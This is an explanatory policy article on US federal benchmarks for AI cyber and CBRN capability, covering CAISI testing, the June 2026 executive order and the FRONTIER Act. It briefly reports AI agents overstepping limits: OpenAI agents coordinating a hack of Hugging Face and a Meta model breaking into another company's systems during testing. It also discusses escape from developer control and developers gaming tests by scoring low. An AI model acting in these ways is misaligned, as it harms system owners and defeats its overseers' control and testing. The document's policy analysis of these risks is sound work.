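# Federal AI benchmarks for cyber and CBRN capability as a basis for frontier regulation

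## Capability benchmarks and the rules they could trigger

Federal AI capability benchmarks are tests that the US government would write and maintain to measure what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can do in cyber offence and in work with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under the proposal, a developer's legal duties would depend on the results. A model with a low score could be sold much like other software, while a high score would oblige the developer to add safeguards, restrict access or submit to outside review.

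Companies that build frontier models currently decide mostly for themselves which abilities count as dangerous, and they set out these decisions in what they call safety frameworks. The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which fall into hazard categories that each require specific safeguards. AI has no such common scale. The statement of purposes in a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, justifies federal tests on the grounds that regulatory decisions should rest on empirical testing.

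### Benchmarks, evaluations, audits and assessments

A capability benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, a scoring rule and a reference level. A cyber benchmark might contain a hundred small computer networks, each with a secret string of characters on a protected machine. The model has to break in and retrieve the string. A program checks the answer, and the score is the share of networks solved. That score is hard to interpret without a reference level, such as the share that professional penetration testers (people whom companies hire to attack their own systems) solve in the same time. A biological benchmark more often consists of written questions, for instance about why a laboratory procedure failed, with a marking key from working scientists.

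A benchmark's tasks and scoring rule stay the same, so an agency can compare two companies' models, or one company's models a year apart. This consistency is the main attraction for a lawmaker, who needs to treat competitors alike.

An evaluation is the wider exercise of testing a model, and may include benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials. In red-teaming, experts spend days trying to get harmful help from the model. In a trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. Red-teaming and trials can reveal abilities that a fixed list of tasks leaves out, but their results are harder to compare because they depend heavily on who the experts were and how long they worked.

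An outside reviewer can check whether a developer follows its own published framework (a compliance audit) or judge whether the framework and safeguards reduce the risk enough (an adequacy assessment). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, makes a similar distinction. It would have large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check how they carry out their framework, internal controls and governance. Organizations certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would periodically conduct technical assessments that cover, among other things, how well safeguards work.

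An audit and an assessment can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test cyber ability once a year. An auditor who finds a dated report for every year will pass the company, but an assessor may conclude that yearly tests are far too rare for models whose abilities change within months. The auditor needs only the company's promise and its records, while the assessor also needs some idea of how dangerous the model is and how much danger is acceptable. A benchmark could help measure the danger, but somebody would still have to set the acceptable limit.

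### Why cyber and CBRN

The harm in these fields can be very large, and it falls on people who never used the model. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarizes a draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic. Under the bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts adds that, judging by the incidents the leading companies have recently disclosed, AI has caused neither damage above $1 billion nor widespread deaths. The case for regulation therefore rests more on what models may soon make possible than on damage already done.

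The evidence for that is stronger in cyber than in biology. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that Anthropic limited the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) later coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. In its biological example, Stanford researchers used AI to help design viruses that attack bacteria, which shows real skill in biological design but is some way from making a weapon.

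Most of the worry concerns misuse by outsiders, who may be paying customers or people who have stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). A model can help an attacker even if its developer behaves well throughout. The victims have no contract with the developer and no say in how carefully it tests, so commercial pressure alone gives the developer less reason to guard against this harm than against faults that annoy its customers. No outsider directed the Hugging Face hack, but a test of cyber ability is relevant to that danger too, because an agent that can't break into other systems can do less harm when it acts in ways its developer didn't intend.

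Government also has knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI's blueprint lists access to classified intelligence, expertise in cybersecurity and CBRN defence, and secure computing environments among the capabilities that no private company can replicate. Writing a good biological benchmark requires knowing which steps have defeated people who tried to make weapons, and much of that knowledge is classified. Publishing the benchmark would also show such people which steps are worth asking about. OpenAI's concession carries some weight because the company would have to take the tests. But OpenAI also uses the blueprint to ask Congress to displace state laws on the same risks, and a strong federal role supports its case for doing so.

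### Compute and revenue as stand-ins for capability

Most laws and bills on frontier AI set their coverage thresholds by computing power or money rather than by what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A failed Utah bill, HB 286, used the same compute threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, as the outlet reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, measures computing by its cost.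 Its tests are more than $100 million in training compute at US cloud prices and at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

These measures have practical advantages. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, using the common rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens requires about 10^26 operations. Revenue appears in company accounts. Neither measure requires a judgment about what is dangerous, and both spare small firms the cost of finding out whether the law applies to them.

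But the formula doesn't account for what the training data contained. Two developers may each use 10^26 operations to train a model, one on general text and the other on a mixture heavy in software flaws and working attacks. A compute threshold treats the two models alike, though the second would probably be much better at hacking. Models also gain ability after the main training run, through further training on particular skills and through tools such as a code editor or a search engine, and a count of training operations may capture little of that gain.

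The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time, as developers find better training methods and teach small models from the outputs of large ones. If it halved every year, to use an illustrative rate, an ability that first appeared at 10^26 operations would need 5 × 10^25 a year later and 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, an eighth of the legal threshold. The law would still cover the newest models, but not cheaper ones with the same dangerous ability. A threshold in dollars would also cover less over time. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so developers could use more compute before the law applied to them, even as the dangerous ability came to require less.

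Revenue can also fail to identify powerful models, because a model earns nothing if its developer keeps it in-house or gives it away. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Kill Switch Act would cover only systems offered to third parties, and that the Hugging Face breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill would therefore probably not have covered that breach, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced.

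Compute and revenue thresholds can still serve as a simple first filter for deciding which developers must take the tests, but they are a poor guide to how much protection a particular model needs. Even as a filter, they work only if someone revises them as training gets more efficient. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as setting obligations according to what a system can do, yet the act's threshold for coverage is still a number of operations. Which companies to cover is also an open question in California, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the choices the state makes as it puts its frontier law into practice.

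### Test, score, threshold, duty, check

Regulation by benchmark has five steps. Testers run the model on the benchmark's tasks (test), count its successes (score), and compare the result with a level fixed in advance (threshold). If the score is above that level, the developer must take some action (duty). An outsider later verifies that the developer took the action and that it worked (check).

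In a hypothetical case, a developer large enough for the law to cover gives the federal testing body a copy of its model, Larkspur, before release. The testers have the model attempt a hundred network break-ins inside a sealed computer system and answer two hundred questions about laboratory work with pathogens. They switch off the company's safeguards during the tests to learn what a thief could do with the raw model.

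Larkspur breaks into 62 of the 100 networks, compared with 55 for professional penetration testers, and correctly answers 58 of the 200 biology questions, compared with 90 for virologists. The regulation sets the cyber threshold at 50 networks and the biology threshold at the virologists' score, so Larkspur exceeds the first and falls well below the second. A regulator could have defended a cyber threshold of 40 or 70 with the same data, and at 70 the company would have had no obligations under the regulation.

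The company must protect the model's weights to a stricter security standard and offer the full cyber functions only to customers whose identity it has verified. In biology, its only new duty is to submit the next version for testing. Six months later, an auditor finds identity checks on file for 1,180 of 1,200 customers. The 20 missing checks breach the rule, but the company can fix them. An assessor then applies with forged papers and gets an account the same afternoon, so an impostor can still get access even though the company has almost fully complied with the rule.

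Mistakes at the start of the chain carry through to the end. If the testers had allowed Larkspur too few attempts, it might have solved only 45 networks. No duty would have followed, and the auditor would have had nothing to audit. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint: its obligations read as a list but form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The most important obligations, including the severe-risk evaluations and the third-party audits, depend on methods that nobody has yet produced.

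The duty a benchmark triggers can be light or heavy. OpenAI's blueprint would eventually require federal testing of the most capable models but would give CAISI no power to block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI uses a cyber capability benchmark to trigger a request instead of a duty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a model that meets a classified benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of early access.

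### US law in December 2026

No federal statute sets a capability benchmark or makes a legal duty depend on one. On 2 December 2026, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* still described states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. Federal testing is voluntary, both at CAISI and under the June executive order. Three states have frontier laws, and Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives their main dates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all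 three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that California's law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims.

Several proposals would go further. In November, an expert group advising California's governor recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The next day, three members of Congress published an outline of a SAFE AI Act but not yet the bill's text, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). One of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors is rewriting that bill, according to Lau, Frame and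 colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress is seated in January will have to be reintroduced in a House and Senate controlled by Democrats.

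## Federal testing so far: CAISI and the classified cyber benchmark

The federal government, through CAISI, already tests unreleased frontier models, but only with their developers' consent, under agreements that date back to 2024. A June 2026 executive order added a classified benchmark for cyber ability and gave the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency.

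### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. The first agreements with companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, followed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier developers.

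The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security" (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, 2026). The work changed little, and CAISI kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan put CAISI in charge of national security assessments. The plan also directed regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, a modest step towards the kind of rule a federal benchmark would support.

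*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to support testing and research on national security. By then it had also renegotiated its older agreements with two other companies to match the administration's priorities. The five companies didn't include Meta, which disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

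In May, the Commerce Department said CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. This shows that CAISI can test models regularly, but not how thorough the tests were. An assessment could mean an afternoon of automated questions or several weeks of work by experts.

NIST's staff are measurement specialists, and few of them would know how a weapons programme fails. CAISI therefore draws on the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group it convenes. TRAINS brings in experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, so people who work on pathogens or nuclear materials can help with tests in their own fields.

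### The published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's methods are easiest to see in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so CAISI could run it on processors it rented and didn't need an agreement. CAISI evaluated the model in April and published the report on 1 May (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance so that it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. The nine benchmarks covered five fields, namely cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The only cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. CAISI took the challenges from a platform that Arizona State University runs. Two other benchmarks were held out, meaning that developers were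 unlikely to have trained on the tasks: a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software in a different programming language.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles, held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
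| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro comes close to the American models on the public tests but falls well behind on the held-out ones. DeepSeek reported that the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A regulator who relied on the company's figures would have overestimated the model by about half a year of progress. DeepSeek may have trained on material that resembled the public tests, or it may have chosen benchmarks that favored it, and CAISI's results don't show which. An American developer would instead be tempted to score low if scoring above a threshold brought new duties.

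To combine the nine results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability pulls ahead. A statistical fit then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match the whole record of successes and failures. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points multiplies the odds of success by three. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are about 3^2.3, or 12.5 times, as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 93%.

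This combined score serves CAISI's purpose of judging which country's models are ahead. It would make a poor legal threshold for cyber, because each of the five fields counts equally. A model that excelled at breaking into computers but was mediocre at mathematics could get the same total as a harmless model that excelled at mathematics but was mediocre at breaking into computers. The separate cyber score avoids this problem, but CAISI doesn't compare it with the performance of human professionals. The evaluation therefore shows that GPT-5.5 solves more than twice as many challenges as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not whether either is dangerous. None of the nine benchmarks measures help with CBRN weapons. The science tests include chemistry and biology, but they measure general expertise.

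Scores also depend on the test conditions. CAISI gave every model the same basic agent software and a limit of 1 million tokens on the cyber benchmark, with different kinds of token weighted differently. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token limits. A law that set a threshold at 70% would have to specify these conditions, or a developer could contest the result by running the test differently.

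A score based on the final answer also does not measure what an agent does along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake while doing it. The equivalent in a cyber test would be an agent that retrieves the hidden string after breaking into a machine outside the exercise.

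CAISI had also published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered their security and censorship as well as their performance. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026) summarizes. In November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. CAISI has since published some guidance for companies, but this doesn't let outsiders check how well the government tests. The guidance includes ten practices for preventing and handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents, which CAISI issued in October with the NSA and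 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework through which developers could take part. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and required them to consult several White House officials and NIST. The order doesn't name CAISI, but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISI has a role in the resulting framework.

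The agencies must first build the benchmark, keep it up to date and set the minimum score for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order contains no score, list of tasks or description of qualifying abilities. It states only that the government will share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

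A developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The 30 days are counted back from this limited release, not from the public launch. If a company planned to give the model to banks and power companies on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January, and the public might not get it until April.

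The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Another part of the order directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A high score thus leads mainly to early access for defenders, whereas under most proposals for regulation by benchmark it would lead to restrictions on the developer.

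The order doesn't restrict a model because of its benchmark result. It doesn't require the developer to add safeguards or let the NSA delay a release, and it states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. A developer could learn that its model had the highest cyber score on record, wait out the 30 days and release it anyway, or decline to submit the model at all. The government has acted more forcefully outside this process, as when it made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

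The Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems will hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats in one place, which could attract attackers. A statute that simply made the existing process compulsory would stop developers from opting out, but narrow criteria and short reviews would be just as much of a problem, and the security risk could remain.

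The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch an error. If the agency chose tasks that were too hard, models with dangerous abilities would fall below the threshold, and the public could not find out. The objection is stronger for a threshold that triggers legal duties than for the present one, because a company subject to those duties would want to appeal and a court would need something to examine.

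The benchmark also covers only cyber capability. The order would not cover a model with the reverse of the hypothetical Larkspur's scores, one that knew more biology than virologists but was worse than professionals at breaking into networks. CAISI could still test that model for biological risks under the voluntary agreements, but it has no published threshold for those risks, and a worrying result would have no set consequence.

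### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that they also gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The next day officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Some of the largest developers had seen no details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* (2026). Semafor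 expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. The White House still had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, since a developer who knew the tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them. The framework, by contrast, contains the rules for taking part, including the terms on which the government gets access to a model and protects the company's secrets. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require the framework's publication, but the order doesn't forbid it either. Officials could presumably have published most of these rules without revealing any test questions.

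Because of the secrecy, companies that were not at the meeting have to decide whether to join a process whose terms they don't know. Nolan reports complaints from smaller AI developers, and critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the public won't learn which companies the framework covers, what the evaluation criteria are, who the trusted partners are, or the reasoning behind any result. It is also unclear whether any allied government can qualify for early access.

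The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with federal car safety testing, a more open system in which government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison is imperfect because publishing a cyber test, unlike publishing crash data, might help attackers. But the government could release a model's overall score, or the fact that it crossed the threshold, without releasing the tasks.

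### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This makes the accord closer to an agreement on company audits than one on federal tests. The commitments are voluntary, though the president called them "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

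On 4 October the president created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. At its first meeting it asked the president's science and technology advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). That work could eventually extend federal benchmarks beyond cyber. The task force's report will also cover standards for advanced models, according to the description of its reported charter in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

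Neither the accord nor the task force has visibly changed how the government tests models. Clayton has prioritized an incident-reporting system and is considering making reports mandatory. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims for itself. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* (2026), he suggests that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to check and enforce. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress has not authorized the task force. Without that authorization, its recommendations could produce more voluntary agreements but could not by themselves make a test score legally binding.

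The administration renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with an order to use "super intelligence" for AI in official documents. According to CNA, The Information reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The NSA director must also consult Cairncross before deciding that a model is covered, so Cairncross would have a role in both civilian and classified federal testing.

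Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others argued that staff closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but the risk of interference is the greater concern for a benchmark with legal consequences, because a developer or a court has to believe that the score would have been the same under a different president.

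### What upkeep would take

CAISI receives $10 million a year. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, has about eight times that budget, or roughly $80 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, costed CAISI's needs item by item and estimated a total of up to $84 million. A draft of the Great American AI Act would provide $100 million a year.

Computing for the simpler tests is a small part of this. At DeepSeek's own price of $3.48 per million output tokens, one attempt at all 285 of CAISI's cyber challenges would cost about $990 with a limit of 1 million tokens per challenge. Other models can cost several times as much, and a simulated attack on a whole company network uses many more tokens, but even a hundred such runs would fit within the current budget. Most of the money would probably go to people and secure facilities.

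The people needed to maintain and run a benchmark are hard to find and keep. It needs specialists to write new tasks when old ones leak or become too easy, professionals to take the test and provide a human score for comparison, and engineers to keep agents from escaping the test environment. Many of those with recent experience work for the companies whose models the government tests. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to become CAISI's director in April 2026. The administration removed him after four days, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

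Classified tests add the cost of classified computing. If testers sent classified questions to a model on a company's ordinary servers, they would reveal the questions to the company and to anyone who had broken into its network. They therefore need to run the model on government machines cleared for classified material, and the developer has to hand over the weights or install the model there under supervision. The government must then guard some of the industry's most valuable files. The executive order addresses this with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, but it provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear what resources the benchmarking will have and which organizations should do it.

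The Energy Department's national laboratories could supply some of what CAISI lacks. They employ cleared staff who design and maintain nuclear weapons, and several also have strong programmes in biology and computing, so they could write test questions that no private firm could lawfully write. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar role in cyber for government-funded research centres run by outside organizations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres would assess models independently, and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

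These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on the government, and several have long worked for the agencies that build the classified benchmark, so they would be more independent of the industry than of the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would add time and expense. Finding the time may be harder than finding the money, because the government has a covered model for at most 30 days before its first release, and an outside team would have to repeat or check the NSA's work in that period.

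Congress would also have to make the work more secure than an executive order can. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would write CAISI into law. Even if such a bill authorized a larger budget, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, usually one year at a time, but a benchmark needs new tasks and retesting for as long as the law relies on it.

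## What the bills and company proposals would do with benchmarks

Most of the main proposals before Congress rely on tests of some kind, but none would write a fixed set of tasks and a pass mark into law. They differ over who would write the tests and who could stop a release after a bad result. The most detailed bill leaves the tests to private assessors, while most of the Senate proposals leave them to a federal agency. OpenAI and Anthropic accept outside testing, but OpenAI would give the federal tester no power to block a model, and Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking one.

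### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it releases. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, needs an adequacy assessment, which is where benchmarks matter.

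An independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence, carries out the assessment. To get the licence, the IVO submits a plan that lists its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, reviews the plan with the help of expert panels and must find every element adequate before granting the licence. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if new technology makes the methods obsolete.

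Two licensed IVOs could therefore use different tests. One might judge Larkspur, the hypothetical model, by how many networks it breaks into, and the other by how many unknown flaws it finds in common software. Larkspur might do alarmingly well at the break-ins but only moderately well at finding flaws. Neither result would show how Larkspur compares with a rival's model that another IVO had tested differently.

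The bill has no pass mark either. An IVO judges whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this standard a "benchmark", but it has no tasks or score. Larkspur's 62 networks would not by themselves create any duty. The model's developer could reply that the same skill helps thousands of customers repair their systems, and competent assessors could disagree widely about whether that benefit outweighs the risk.

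The bill covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These are incidents in which a model has helped someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, has carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or has escaped its developer's or user's control. Help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". That phrase would affect how IVOs design their tests, because a benchmark of textbook questions would mostly measure help that the definition excludes.

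After each assessment, at least once every six months, the IVO reports any weaknesses and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file the reports. It sets no specific fine for failing to make a recommended correction, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

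The Secretary of Commerce has the power to block a model. If an IVO decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can also act without a referral. A provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so the decision is due by day 40. A final order can then last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Courts can't review the provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issues a final one, so a developer may have to wait about six weeks to get before a judge.

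Under the FRONTIER Act, this procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. The clause responds to a real problem. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the Trump administration made Anthropic block all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators complained in August that such decisions came from a "black-box" process. The act would require an order on these grounds to include written reasons and an end date.

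The bill allows for a federal benchmark but does not require one. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before issuing a final order, and the developer can see any existing assessment at its hearing. If the Secretary has published no methods, a written statement of facts and reasons is enough. A Secretary who wanted wide discretion would have some reason not to publish a test, since a company could argue in court that officials had misapplied it. But the court can set aside an order it finds arbitrary, and a sound published test would make that less likely.

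The Under Secretary reviews the coverage thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Only Congress could lower it, by amending the act. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds to exempt companies that become covered only because inflation has increased their revenue and spending.

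The U.S. House text would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers over frontier AI transparency, outside assessment or incident reporting. States could not newly require developers to disclose the benchmarks and thresholds they use to test for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The clause has no end date. An earlier draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would thus largely prevent states from imposing their own benchmarks, but would not require the federal government to write any.

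By November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan's rewrite would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors largely without people. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

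### Bills that would give testing to the government

The proposal closest in scope to a federal benchmark for cyber and CBRN capability is S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, describes the bill as dealing exclusively with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill went to the Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended. Most later proposals also cover loss of control, which a test of whether a model can help with weapons would not measure.

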